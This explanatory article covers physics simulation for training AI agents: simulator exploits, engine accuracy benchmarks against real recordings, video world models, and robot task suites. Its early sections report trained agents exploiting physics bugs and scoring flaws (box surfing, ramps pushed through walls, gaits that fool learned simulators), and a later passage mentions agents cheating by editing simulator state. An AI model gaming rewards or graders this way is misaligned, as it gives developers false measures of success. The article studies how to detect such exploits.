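Suppose a 10-gram cell lands at 0.2 metres per second on ground that acts as a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. With a 10-millisecond step, the cell can sink 2 millimetres before the engine detects the contact. The spring then pushes with 2 newtons for a whole step, and the cell leaves at 1.8 metres per second, nine times its landing speed. With a 1-millisecond step, it leaves at about its landing speed. Cheney's team changed the rule for the time step, raised the minimum number of cells and added damping at the ground.

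Other odd results broke no physical law. Sims scored walking creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A 10-metre tower that topples moves its centre 5 metres sideways, an average of half a metre per second over the ten seconds. Sims fixed this flaw in the scoring by giving the creatures time to fall before the measurement began.

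*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from 2024. Batra and colleagues were looking for walking styles with every possible amount of foot contact, including none, which they had thought impossible. They removed the rule that ended an episode when the simulated humanoid's torso dropped too low. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along the ground with its hips, its feet almost never touching the floor.

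### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned one when they could see at least one hider. The agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but earned no reward for doing so.

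After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes first.

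Building shelters and climbing ramps would work in the real world, but surfing on a box would not. If a person stands on a box and pulls at it, the box pulls back just as hard, so the two can't speed off together. The agents could surf because their movement action applied an external force to their bodies, even when they weren't touching the floor. Dharna and colleagues call surfing a bug in the physics simulator, but by Baker and colleagues' account, it came from the rule for the agents' actions, and the simulator, MuJoCo, only calculated the effect of the force it received.

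The hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at just the right angle, which sent them through the outer wall. This was an engine error, since MuJoCo should have kept the ramp and the wall apart. MuJoCo's soft contacts may have contributed, because they can let objects overlap under a strong push.

A third exploit came from a design omission, the lack of a boundary in early versions of the world. The hiders picked up a wall panel and ran away behind it, staying out of sight indefinitely. The researchers added outer walls and a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

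The simulation's rules allowed surfing from the start, but the agents had little use for it until the hiders had locked the ramps away. Surfing also didn't appear in simpler worlds without walls, where agents went through at most four of the six stages of strategy. A short training run in such a world would therefore have missed it.

### Policies that pass through themselves

Agents can also exploit contacts that the engine leaves out. The humanoid policies whose score fell from 0.87 to 0.75 in *∇Mimic* had trained with collisions between the robot's own limbs turned off. Changing the collision shapes accounted for only about 0.02 of the drop, and changing the number of solver iterations had no measurable effect. This suggests that the policies had learned to move an arm or a leg through another part of the body. Such movements could be harmless in an animation but would make a real robot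 hit itself.

Some agents train in learned simulators, which are neural networks trained on recordings to predict the next state of the world. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent this way to play the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, but these movements didn't work in the real game.

The same problem affects legged robots. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports on rebuilt learned simulators for the four-legged ANYmal D. The simulators matched recordings held back from training. But policies trained in the single-network versions fell in all 80 test episodes in a physics engine, though they had fallen in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the learned simulators.

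The 10,000 rows of recorded data contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Even when the researchers gave them the true history of a robot about to fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. Training then led the policies into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those reached by the policy from the simulator's original developers. The networks' predictions for the trained policies were wrong in those situations, and the errors favoured them.

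### Dangers that training never included

A gap in the training world can also leave an agent without a behaviour it needs. DeepMind's XLand is a large collection of computer-generated 3D worlds and games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that trained on a huge variety of XLand tasks and then faced new ones designed by hand. In one of these, the agents needed to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object, but they fell in and could not get out.

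XLand's physics engine simulated the chasm and the fall without difficulty, but the program that generated the training worlds had never produced a place without an exit. A fall during training at most delayed an agent, so avoiding edges would have brought little or no extra reward. The researchers suggest that the agents assume they can't get trapped. A simpler reading is that training had never given them a reason to distinguish a chasm from an ordinary drop. Training some agents with chasms and others without would show how much of the failure comes from their absence from training.

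Agents can sometimes cope with a situation that training left out. In another XLand test, the target was on an upper floor with no ramp, a layout that also could not occur in training. The agent threw objects until a slab landed with one end on the upper floor, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up. This was a single episode, and luck may have played a part, since agents failed when they had to build several ramps. The agent could also keep throwing objects until something worked, whereas it had only one attempt at the chasm.

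More training can quickly fill some gaps in agents' skills. The XLand agents at first failed to lead a following player to a particular floor, but they succeeded consistently after about 30 minutes of further training on that task. A low score can also result from a fault in the simulator rather than a missing skill. One of XLand's test tasks was impossible because a rare physics bug placed the target outside the area that agents could reach.

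### How researchers detect and reduce exploits

One check is to add up the energy. In every time step, the engine can calculate

unexplained energy = change in total energy − work done by motors and other outside forces

The total energy includes the energy of motion, height and any stretched springs. Friction and impacts turn some of it into heat, so the change in the total, minus any work done by motors, should be zero or negative, apart from small rounding errors. The cell that landed at 0.2 metres per second and left at 1.8 would clearly fail this check, because its energy of motion rose from 0.2 to 16 millijoules without any work from a motor.

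An energy check could miss box surfing because the force that moves the agent counts as motor work. A momentum check would catch it, because the agent and box together can't gain horizontal speed unless something outside them pushes, and the floor was only slowing them down.

Overlap between objects is also easy to measure, but the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that researchers who train simulated hands rarely measure it in the motions the trained policy produces. If they measure it at all, they usually do so in the reference motions the hand is supposed to imitate. For example, the paper on Omnigrasp, a grasping method, reports 94.6% success but no measure of overlap. The survey recommends reporting the deepest overlap and the share of video frames in which overlap exceeds 2 millimetres.

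An overlap visible in a video may not be a physics error. *DeVI* (2026) explains that the detailed shapes drawn on the screen can overlap while the simpler collision shapes only touch. Real overlaps can still remain when a solver stops early. To reduce them, *DeVI* penalizes the power used by the hand's joints, so forcing the fingers into an object earns the policy less reward.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce behavior that looks impossible. If a few lines of code can push a ramp through a wall, developers can study the error without retraining the agents. The textbook also recommends logging real measures of success separately from the training reward, because an exploit often raises only the reward.

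Replaying an episode with one setting changed can identify the cause. Zhou and colleagues had to replay each episode from its first step, because PhysX can't exactly restore a saved state once objects are touching. Their monitor adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing to each 4-millisecond step in RoboTwin, or roughly two to three seconds per simulated second. That is manageable for a few hundred test episodes but would slow training considerably.

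Replaying the same actions with a smaller time step can be misleading, because a walking robot may fall over just from its feet landing slightly earlier. It is safer to run the policy at both time steps, letting it react to what happens, and compare its average scores over many episodes. A sound gait should score about the same at both, while the gait of Cheney's vibrating robots should stop working at the smaller one. This check does not detect errors that don't depend on the time step, such as missing collisions between limbs.

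Testing a policy in a second physics engine may reveal behaviors that rely on an error in the first, if the second engine doesn't share that error. But moving a policy between engines often involves other changes. For its mug-grasping test in Newton, *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* used simplified collision shapes for the finger pads and the mug handle to get stable contacts. If the policy had depended on a detail of the original shapes, any change in its score could have come from either the engine or the shapes.

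Varying the physics during training makes exploits less rewarding. Suppose an exploit earns 3 points when it works and nothing when it doesn't, while normal walking always earns 1. A policy that has to use the same method in every training world does better with the exploit only if it works in more than a third of them. But if the agent can test the exploit at the start of an episode without losing much reward, it may learn to use it wherever it works and walk elsewhere.

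Designers can also change the task so that fragile tricks no longer work. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) warns that grasp training can produce precarious two-finger pinches or grips that depend on particular contact points. The researchers instead fixed the simulated hand palm up and trained it to catch objects, which favoured grips that wrapped around the object and touched it at many points.

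### Exploits as tests of an engine

Lehman and colleagues see a benefit in exploits because they reveal hidden errors that developers can then fix. Some developers train agents to find them. Normally they have to fix one exploit before a new agent will find the next, because every agent converges on the one that earns the most reward. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes a way to avoid this in the ice hockey game NHL26 by giving each new agent no reward for strategies similar to those of earlier agents. The agents found several ways to score, which gave the testers a list of possible exploits to examine.

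Researchers can also find engine errors without training an agent. In *PHYFU*, Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) used a program that varied the starting conditions of simulations and checked whether the results obeyed basic physical laws. They found more than 5,000 inputs that produced errors across four engines.

These methods are good for finding errors, but an engine that passes them may still be unrealistic. Agents search only for reward, so they reveal errors that help them and avoid the ones that get in their way. Tests based on physical laws miss wrong values that break no law. If the simulated floor has so much friction that the agent can't move its box, the simulation can still obey conservation of energy and momentum. The agent never learns to push the box to the food, and it does nothing strange enough to alert a developer.

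## Simulators measured against real objects

A simulator can use a value that is wrong but breaks no physical law, such as too much friction on the floor. To find that error, someone has to push a real box across a real floor and compare the results. A robot's success or failure is a less direct test because, as Abderezaei and colleagues argue, it mixes the solver's errors with those of the policy and the real world. They prefer to compare solvers with exact formulas for simple motions, such as a rod pushing a box. But nobody has an exact formula for a towel flung onto a table, so simulations of most materials have to be compared with recordings of real objects.

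### Twenty-two experiments and 1,560 trials

*GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has perhaps the broadest set of such recordings, covering about 1,560 trials of 22 kinds of experiment: eight with rigid objects, six with cloth, seven with soft blocks and beams, and one with a rope. Wooden, plastic and metal cubes slide down slopes and ride on a turntable. Fabric hangs, stretches and flaps, and blocks of soft and hard foam twist and bend. Sixteen infrared cameras tracked reflective markers 180 times a second, with an error of less than a millimetre. The researchers recorded 20 trials of each experiment used for scoring.

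They also measured the materials separately. For friction, they let an object slide down a slope at an angle θ, measured its acceleration a and calculated

μ = (g sin θ − a) / (g cos θ)

A wooden cube accelerated down a 30-degree plank at 2.58 metres per second squared, which gives a friction coefficient of 0.27. Collisions on a nearly frictionless air rail gave the coefficient of restitution, which is the speed after a collision divided by the speed before it. Machines stretched and bent the fabrics to measure their stiffness, and compression tests measured the stiffness of the foam.

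The researchers then rebuilt 14 of the 22 experiments in Isaac Sim 6.0.0, Genesis 1.12.0 and Newton 1.3.0. They entered the measured values and left the other physics settings at their defaults. For rigid objects, Isaac Sim used PhysX, Genesis used its own solver, and Newton used MuJoCo. For cloth, Isaac Sim used finite elements, Genesis used position-based dynamics, and Newton used vertex block descent. For foam, Isaac Sim used finite elements, and the other two used versions of the material point method.

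Real trials differ slightly even when nobody changes anything, so a simulation can't match all of them. Wang and colleagues averaged the real trials frame by frame and calculated

score = (distance of the simulation from the real average) / (typical distance of one real trial from that average)

A score below 1 means the simulated object stayed closer to the average than a real one usually does. The distance is measured between positions for rigid objects, and for foam it is the difference in the areas of small triangles formed by neighbouring markers.

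For cloth, the score uses Gaussian curvature at the markers. The score can miss a clean roll or fold because this curvature is zero for a sheet rolled into a tube, just as it is for a flat sheet.

| Experiment | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Rubber ball bouncing | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
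| Satin, stretched | 0.73 | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| Satin, hanging | 7.94 | 11.73 | 19.90 |
| Satin, flung | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Soft foam, stretched | 16.15 | 10.05 | 15.46 |
| Soft foam, sheared | 26.13 | 15.26 | 26.57 |
| Hard foam, stretched | 11.29 | 1.74 | 10.75 |

### Sliding, bouncing and colliding

The scores are easier to judge as distances. On the turntable, a real metal cube typically strayed 13 millimetres from the average path. The simulated cube strayed about 2 millimetres in Isaac Sim and 270 millimetres in Newton.

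Wang and colleagues don't identify the cause of Newton's error. Objects held by MuJoCo's soft contacts creep, but with typical settings (d = 0.95 and a damping of 100 per second) a cube on the verge of slipping would creep only about 5 millimetres in the three seconds of the recording, so Newton's cube probably slid outright. Something similar seems to have happened on the slope where the real cubes barely moved. Isaac Sim and Genesis scored below 0.1 there with all three materials, while Newton's cubes strayed by more than a centimetre in a third of a second.

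Newton did better when the real cube moved more. At another turntable speed, the recordings last only about 0.6 seconds, presumably because the cube slid off. With the metal cube at that speed, Newton scored 1.97 and Isaac Sim scored 5.70. A reader who saw only the table's turntable row would draw the wrong conclusion about which engine simulates friction better.

The bouncing ball was harder for all three engines. Its restitution is 0.58, so after a fall of 50 centimetres it should bounce to about 17. The simulated balls were typically off by 8 centimetres in Isaac Sim and 12 in the other two. MuJoCo has no setting for restitution, and by default the damping in its soft contacts absorbs nearly all of the bounce. Genesis uses similar contacts, which may be why it scored almost the same as Newton. Part of the error was in the timing, especially for Isaac Sim. When the researchers stretched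 or compressed the motion in time to get the best match, Isaac Sim's score fell from 15.63 to 5.58, and the other two scores fell from more than 22 to just under 15.

Wang and colleagues also tested a Newton's cradle with five metal balls. In the real cradle, the last ball left with 93% of the first ball's momentum. It left with 19% in Isaac Sim and 24% in Newton, and Genesis produced no usable simulation. Balls that didn't bounce at all would swing off together with 20% of the momentum each, so the collisions in Isaac Sim and Newton had almost no bounce.

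The fault may lie in the input. In a description of the cradle for another test, the researchers gave the balls a restitution of 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with a 93% transfer. If they gave the engines the same value, the engines may have simulated the collision fairly accurately, but with the wrong restitution.

Isaac Sim and Newton did better on a single pendulum, making its period about 10% too long, but Genesis made it two and a half times too long. Over 100 seconds, the pendulum lost 3.4% of its energy in Isaac Sim and 2.2% in Newton, but gained 4.1% in Genesis.

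### Why the cloth and foam scores are hard to read

The measured stiffness of a fabric can't always go straight into an engine. Isaac Sim's cloth needs a Poisson's ratio ν, which describes how much a sheet narrows as it stretches. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the stretching stiffness K_s and the shearing stiffness K_sh:

ν = K_s / (2 K_sh) − 1

Woven cloth resists stretching along its threads but shears easily. If its stretching stiffness, K_s, is 1,000 newtons per metre and its shearing stiffness, K_sh, is 50, the formula gives a Poisson's ratio, ν, of 9. The researchers' configuration only allowed values below 0.5, so they would have entered 0.45. The simulated cloth would then resist shearing about seven times too strongly and drape less easily. The Genesis cloth model had no separate setting for shearing stiffness.

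The scores also depend on how much the real cloth varied. Isaac Sim's errors before the division were similar for stretched satin and stretched rayon, at 0.15 and 0.18, but its scores were 0.73 and 7.43 because the real satin trials varied about nine times as much as the rayon ones. Satin is the fabric in Wang and colleagues' main table, so the table makes cloth stretching look more accurate than it was for the other five fabrics.

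The divisor is much smaller for flinging, because real flung satin varied by only 0.016, compared with 1.92 for hanging satin. Surprisingly, the fast movement was far more repeatable than the cloth at rest, and the researchers don't explain why. The small divisor inflates the scores of all three engines, but it can't explain the gap between them because it is the same for each. Isaac Sim's error for flung satin was 15 times that of Genesis, for reasons still unknown, even though Isaac Sim was the most accurate of the three for hanging satin.

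Isaac Sim's and Newton's scores were within 8% of each other in all eight foam tests, although the two simulators calculate foam in very different ways. Unrelated solvers are unlikely to make the same mistake eight times by chance, so part of the error probably comes from something they share, such as the material values or the way the researchers set up and tracked the foam.

The stiffness value may explain some of the high scores. Wang and colleagues took it from the first, straight part of the foam's stress curve, and foam behaves differently when it deforms a lot. The tracking may also contribute. Simulated foam has no markers, so a program follows the point of the material nearest to each marker's position, which can be up to a centimetre away. If the markers are 3 centimetres apart, an error of 1 centimetre can change the area of a triangle between them by a third before the foam has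 moved. But Genesis scored 1.74 for stretched hard foam, so the test doesn't give every simulation a high score.

All three engines used a time step of 5.6 milliseconds for rigid objects and cloth, and 1.1 milliseconds for foam because the foam simulations diverged at longer steps. Using the same time steps for every engine may have put some engines at a disadvantage, since those that Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared in 2015 needed very different time steps to simulate the same grasp.

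The engine tests also leave out some of the materials that simulators handle worst. None of the 22 experiments involves a liquid, and the researchers recorded a rope but didn't test any engine on it. The tests don't include robot tasks either, whereas *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) replays a real robot's recorded commands in several engines.

### Measured values and fitted values

Many laboratories adjust a simulator's default settings until it matches a recording, which usually lowers the error. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) did this for Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, searching for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table.

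| | Drake | MuJoCo | Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error | 1.4 cm | 2.5 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Average rotation error | 16.5° | 21.7° | 16.5° |
| Best-fitting friction coefficient | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Errors of one or two centimetres are small for a cube that tumbles and slides. But the researchers had measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 by tilting the table, and the fitted value was about half that for Drake and twice that for Bullet. The fitted value makes up for other faults in each engine's contact rule, so it is no longer really a property of acrylic and wood. An engine can therefore do worse with the true coefficient than with a false one, so the scores in *GAUGE* may not be the best that each engine can do.

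Fitting did not remove every error. The real cube hardly bounced (its restitution was 0.125), but the simulated cubes in Drake and Bullet bounced even less. In some tosses, the simulated cube slid along the table when the real one bounced and came to rest on a different face. MuJoCo's cube bounced more, but it also sank further into the table, and no setting improved MuJoCo's average.

Acosta and colleagues also simulated 22 landings of Cassie, a two-legged robot, for 50 milliseconds around each impact. Drake and MuJoCo both predicted the vertical speed of the robot's pelvis well, but they did worse when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet. The simulated robot then twisted too sharply, probably because its feet touched the ground at single points, which don't resist twisting.

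The researchers left out Isaac Gym because it didn't let them adjust the softness of its contacts, and its accuracy on the cube tosses was poor without that adjustment. An engine like this can be much less accurate with default settings than with fitted ones.

### Moving cloth

Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation*, fitted simulator settings for cloth even more thoroughly. Two robot arms held a 50 by 70 centimetre cloth by its corners and either flung it or slowly lowered and dragged it across a table, while a depth camera recorded its surface. For each of three cloths and both movements, they ran two automatic searches, of 500 rounds each, for the best settings in MuJoCo, Bullet, Flex and SOFA. Their main measure was the average distance from each point of the simulated cloth to the nearest point of the real one.

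For the slow drag of a towel, the average distance was between 8 and 10 centimetres in all four engines. For the fling, it was about 8 centimetres in MuJoCo and SOFA, but 16 in Bullet and 17 in Flex. Each distance is the sum of the sideways, vertical and depth errors, so the straight-line errors are smaller. When the researchers compared the real cloths with each other, a flung towel and a flung linen cloth differed by 4 to 5 centimetres, which is less than the difference between the real towel and the simulated ones, even after fitting.

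MuJoCo became much more accurate as Blanco-Mulero and colleagues shortened the time step, going from 10 to 1,000 updates per second, but Flex and SOFA didn't improve. The researchers concluded that every engine needs new settings whenever the time step changes.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)*, moved on from rags to whole garments. They measured the stretching and bending stiffness of the fabrics with instruments, as Wang and colleagues later did, and fitted only friction and damping, using one representative garment. They then compared PyBullet, Isaac Sim and their own simulator, GarmentDynamics, with recordings of two robot arms lifting, folding and flinging seven garments. These are the average distances from the real surface to the simulated one:

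| | PyBullet | Isaac Sim | GarmentDynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding | 2.7 cm | 3.3 cm | 2.0 cm |
| Lifting | 3.9 cm | 4.0 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Flinging | 6.4 cm | 6.1 cm | 4.1 cm |

The figures don't cover gripping, because the simulation moved the held points of the garment directly. When the researchers also simulated the robot, PyBullet's grippers failed to hold the garments or passed through them. Some of the researchers work for Style3D, a company whose instruments and fabric tests also supplied the cloth data for *GAUGE*, so the two sets of measurements aren't fully independent.

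Hu and colleagues also ran their simulator on one of Blanco-Mulero's cloths, and their better cloth model helped much less with fast movement than with slow. For the slow drag, its error was 3.9 centimetres, compared with 7.2 for the best earlier engine. For the fling, its error was 6.2 centimetres, compared with 6.7 for MuJoCo, a difference well within the variation between runs. They blame noise in the recorded positions of the robots' grip. Air resistance is another likely cause, since a cloth is light and has a large surface.

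### Ropes

Few researchers have compared fast-moving simulated ropes with real ones. *DeformX* did so using a 2-metre rope attached to a robot arm, which moved one end back and forth 1.2 times a second. Cameras tracked 20 markers along the rope. The researchers then adjusted two simulated ropes to match the real one. One was a chain of rigid capsules in Isaac Sim, and the other was an elastic rod. Both had small errors of about the same size.

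The researchers then used each model to train a robot on a different movement, swinging the rope so that its tip passed close to a target. In simulation, the tip came within 5 centimetres with either model. On the real robot, it missed three targets by an average of 15, 26 and 30 centimetres after training with the chain model, and by 7, 7 and 6 centimetres after training with the rod model. This difference was not apparent from the recording used to fit the models. A good fit to one movement is therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate for a faster one, and this probably holds for cloth and foam too.

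The researchers built the rod model themselves, and the two differed on only one kind of task, but the gap is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. A later version of the software, in *Point It, Strike It* (2026), adds air resistance to the rod for fast swings.

### Liquids

There seems to be no equivalent of *GAUGE* for liquids, that is, no large set of repeated real pours with measured viscosity and surface tension on which several engines have been scored. In their published checks of Alloy, Gupta and Rohilla compared its simulated liquids, mostly at rest, with formulas.

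In *Vision-based robot manipulation of transparent liquid containers in a laboratory setting*, Schober, Güldenring and colleagues (2024) simulated 6,805 pours from laboratory bottles and flasks in NVIDIA Flex, which represents liquid as particles. They stored the starting volume, the volume that reached the other container and the volume spilled for each pour. When a real robot has to pour a given amount, a program picks the stored pour with the lowest total of three numbers: the difference in starting volume, the difference between the volume received and the volume wanted, and the volume spilled. The robot then repeats that pour's movement.

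Real pours of this kind can show whether the right amount arrives, but they provide little evidence of whether the simulated stream has the right shape or speed. A robot that needs to catch a stream or stop a drip depends on both.

Other researchers have used real liquids to correct a simulation, which is different from measuring its accuracy. *Reasoning About Liquids via Closed-Loop Simulation* (2017) repeatedly moves the simulated liquid closer to the real liquid in camera images. *To Stir or Not to Stir* (2019) adjusts a simulator's inputs until its liquid behaves like the real one. These inputs are not in physical units, so nobody can check them against a laboratory measurement of viscosity, and they might not suit a different simulator.

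### Video models as simulators

A video world model is a neural network that generates the next frames of a scene instead of solving equations of motion. It learns from large amounts of video showing water, towels and ropes in great variety. If such a model predicted their motion accurately, nobody would need to write a solver for each material.

Wang and colleagues used five of their rigid-body experiments to test six of these models: two versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos3, Wan-2.2, Wan-2.7, Seedance 2.0 and Genie 3. Each model received a photograph of the starting position and a text description of the scene, including the friction coefficient where it mattered. A program then tracked the object through the generated video and used the object's known size to convert pixels into metres.

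An object that starts from rest and accelerates steadily covers a distance proportional to the square of the time. The researchers therefore plotted distance against time squared and checked the line's straightness and slope. A straight line means that the acceleration is steady, and the slope gives its value.

The models often reproduced the rough form of the motion but with very inaccurate acceleration. For the falling rubber ball, one version of Cosmos3 produced the straightest line, but its acceleration was 0.088 metres per second squared instead of 9.81, so a fall of half a metre would take 3.4 seconds instead of 0.3. Seedance 2.0 came closest to the real acceleration, at 1.84. On the slope, the best result for the wooden cube was 2.06, against a real value of 2.58. The real metal cube slides slightly faster than the wooden one, but no model exceeded 0.43 for it.

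The pendulum videos from Wan-2.2 and Genie 3 followed the curve of a swinging pendulum with a fit of 0.99 out of 1. But their periods were 1.93 and 1.90 seconds, compared with 1.06 seconds for the real pendulum. A real pendulum would have to be more than three times as long to swing that slowly.

A developer could not correct the models' motion by speeding up every video by the same factor. To match reality, Seedance 2.0's video would have to play 2.3 times as fast for the falling ball, 3 times as fast for the pendulum and 6 times as fast for the metal cube on the slope.

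Giving four of the models a list of faults to avoid, such as objects that defy gravity, didn't reliably help. With the list, the larger Cosmos3 model's falling ball came much closer to a straight line, but its wooden cube on the slope ended up much further from one.

The video models outperformed the physics engines in one case. The Newton's cradle in a Wan-2.2 video transferred 76% of the momentum on average, closer to the real 93% than either engine came. Wan-2.2 may have learned how a cradle looks from videos of cradles, whereas the engines depended on a restitution value that was probably wrong. The video models still failed to produce a usable cradle in six of the ten settings. The results appear to rest on one video per setting, so a second attempt could turn out differently.

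Other tests had similar results. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests one physical concept at a time so that researchers can tell which one a model got wrong. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) reports that when a real robot carried out the movements in generated videos, the success rate fell to about zero for most models.

Wang and colleagues left cloth and foam out of the video test because current models still handle them poorly. For liquids, some developers now train video models on the output of ordinary solvers. The training set of *FluidGen* (2026) contains 13,125 simulated videos and about 22,000 real ones. In *Physics-Grounded Fluid Video Generation with a Simulation Dataset and Dual-Stream Optical-Flow Supervision* (2026), training on simulated fluids made the generated ones more realistic, according to both human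 viewers and a direct check of the flow.

Video models trained on simulated water also learn the solver's errors, which limits how far they can replace solvers. The real footage could correct some of these errors. *FluidGen* reports that a purely physics-based method, given several camera views, did not reproduce complex flows satisfactorily. But the paper's scores on real fluids mostly measure how similar the images look, so a video can score well and still show the wrong amount of water in the bowl.

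An agent also needs more than images. If it lifts a jug, it should feel the weight, but a generated video contains no forces. The agent must be able to act in the scene too, and five of the six models in Wang and colleagues' test only continue a picture. Because training rewards whatever works in the simulated world, a policy would probably learn to exploit errors such as a ball that takes three seconds to fall.

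Video models could be useful sooner where timing and force don't matter much, for example to show an agent that a tipped jug empties or that a pulled rope brings its load along. They could also draw the scene while a solver calculates the motion. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers on world models, describes designs that divide the work this way, with a neural network producing the images. Such a design can make a ball fall at the right speed, but someone still has to write a solver for water. Only 34 of the 200 papers made physics one of their main contributions.

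## Training agents with liquids, cloth and ropes

Solvers for water, cloth and rope have existed for years, but most of the worlds in which agents train and take tests still contain only rigid objects. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, assembled a large collection of such worlds, with 1,156 tasks in 35 suites. They use it to test coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, in this case to control simulated robots. All 35 suites simulate rigid bodies with friction. The appendix on physics lists cloth, ropes or liquids in only three:

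- In RoboARC (106 tasks), robots untie knots, thread ropes through holes and fold blankets. The ropes are soft bodies, and the blankets run on a cloth solver for graphics chips.
- A suite of 54 tasks comes from *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that pairs simulated tasks with 18 real-world ones. It includes folding cloth and handling liquids made of particles, both calculated by PhysX on a graphics chip.
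- In BEHAVIOR-1K (100 tasks), robots do housework. The simulator can fill containers with particles and keeps track of whether food has been sliced or cooked.

These three suites contain 22% of the tasks. The share that involves soft or liquid materials is smaller, because many of their 260 tasks, such as assembling IKEA furniture in RoboARC, need only rigid parts.

Other suites use stand-ins for water, and *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) describes several of them. In the kitchen suite RoboCasa365, the stream from a tap is a marked region of space that switches on when the handle turns. A lettuce counts as rinsed once it has spent more than 25 steps, or about 1.25 seconds, in that region. An agent can learn to open the tap and hold the lettuce under it, but it gains nothing by turning the lettuce over. In the laboratory suite AutoBio, the surface of a liquid is a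 flat plane that swings like a pendulum, so it can tilt but can't break into drops. LabUtopia, another laboratory suite, has particle liquids, but it checks for pouring by testing whether the vessel has tilted past a certain angle, so an agent could pass even if it emptied the beaker onto the table.

Aggarwal and Welleck also compared 18 earlier benchmarks. Ten had at least one task with a liquid, six had at least one with cloth, and five had both. Only Hu and colleagues, who made a garment benchmark, checked their simulated physics against real measurements.

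The time steps in *Embodied First Exam* range from 1 millisecond to a sixtieth of a second, the step in LabUtopia. According to *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), RoboDojo updates its physics every 4 milliseconds and takes a new action from the agent on every tenth update. Water that has fallen 5 centimetres moves about 4 millimetres in one of RoboDojo's steps and 17 millimetres in one of LabUtopia's. Unless the liquid solver divides the longer step further, a thin stream could jump through the wall of a beaker.

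### Why some tasks can't be replayed

Wang and colleagues grade part of their test by replaying the agent's actions. In the Privileged Setting, the agent can read the exact state of the simulator and restart as often as it likes, and it usually submits a list of actions. A separate program then rebuilds the scene, repeats the actions and checks the result. This prevents a simple form of cheating, in which the agent moves a cup by editing the simulator's memory.

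Replaying an agent's actions works only if they lead to the same result each time, and with RoboDojo's cloth and liquids they don't. RoboDojo therefore offers these tasks only in the Standard Setting, where the agent has only the robot's sensors, normally can't restart, and is graded on the live run. RoboDojo has 54 tasks but only 102 tests across the settings, so about six tasks probably have no replayed version.

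The likely cause is the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers. Thousands of threads each contribute a force, and the chip adds the forces in the order the threads finish, which can vary between runs. Because of rounding, a different order can give a different total. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. The differences in a simulation are far smaller, but they can grow as a towel falls until a fold lands on the other side. This variation is avoidable. RoboARC also simulates its blankets on a graphics chip, but its solver produces the same result every time.

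Some tasks with rigid objects don't replay exactly either. For four suites, including RoboDojo and BEHAVIOR-1K, the grading program makes up to three attempts and accepts the answer if any of them succeeds. If a list of actions works with probability p, it passes with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

so actions that work half the time pass 88% of the time.

Variation between runs is mostly harmless for training, since a policy that depended on one exact splash would be useless on a real robot. But it makes faults harder to trace. Zhou and colleagues found the false contacts in the basket task by replaying episodes with one setting changed, a method that doesn't work when episodes come out differently even with the same settings.

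### What coding agents do with ropes and blankets

The eight agents in the exam failed 66% of the stages they reached that involved changing a material, such as pouring, folding, untangling or wiping, and 20% of those that involved a mechanism, such as opening a door or pressing a button. Each kind of stage occurs mostly in a few suites, so differences in robots and success rules may explain part of this gap. The material stages also include all the painting tasks.

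In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 had to thread a rope through six holes in a wall. It located the holes and the coiled rope in depth images, but it lost its grip on the rope every time it turned the wrist and never got it through a hole. This happened even though the task includes a grasp aid, a rigid attachment that holds whatever the gripper has grasped until the pull exceeds 60 to 65 newtons for 20 milliseconds.

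Gemini 3.8 Flash passed a blanket test that seven other agents failed, although it is a much weaker model. It worked out where the corners were, grasped the two far ones with both grippers, folded the blanket in half and ran four short programs to adjust it. Each agent had only one attempt, so Gemini's success may have been luck.

### SoftGym and its shortcuts

Coding agents bring knowledge of ropes and blankets with them from their earlier training. To see what an agent can learn from practice alone, researchers need an environment for reinforcement learning. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *SoftGym*, built ten such tasks with water, cloth and rope, at a time when the standard benchmarks had only rigid objects. All ten run on NVIDIA's particle engine Flex. The main six are these:

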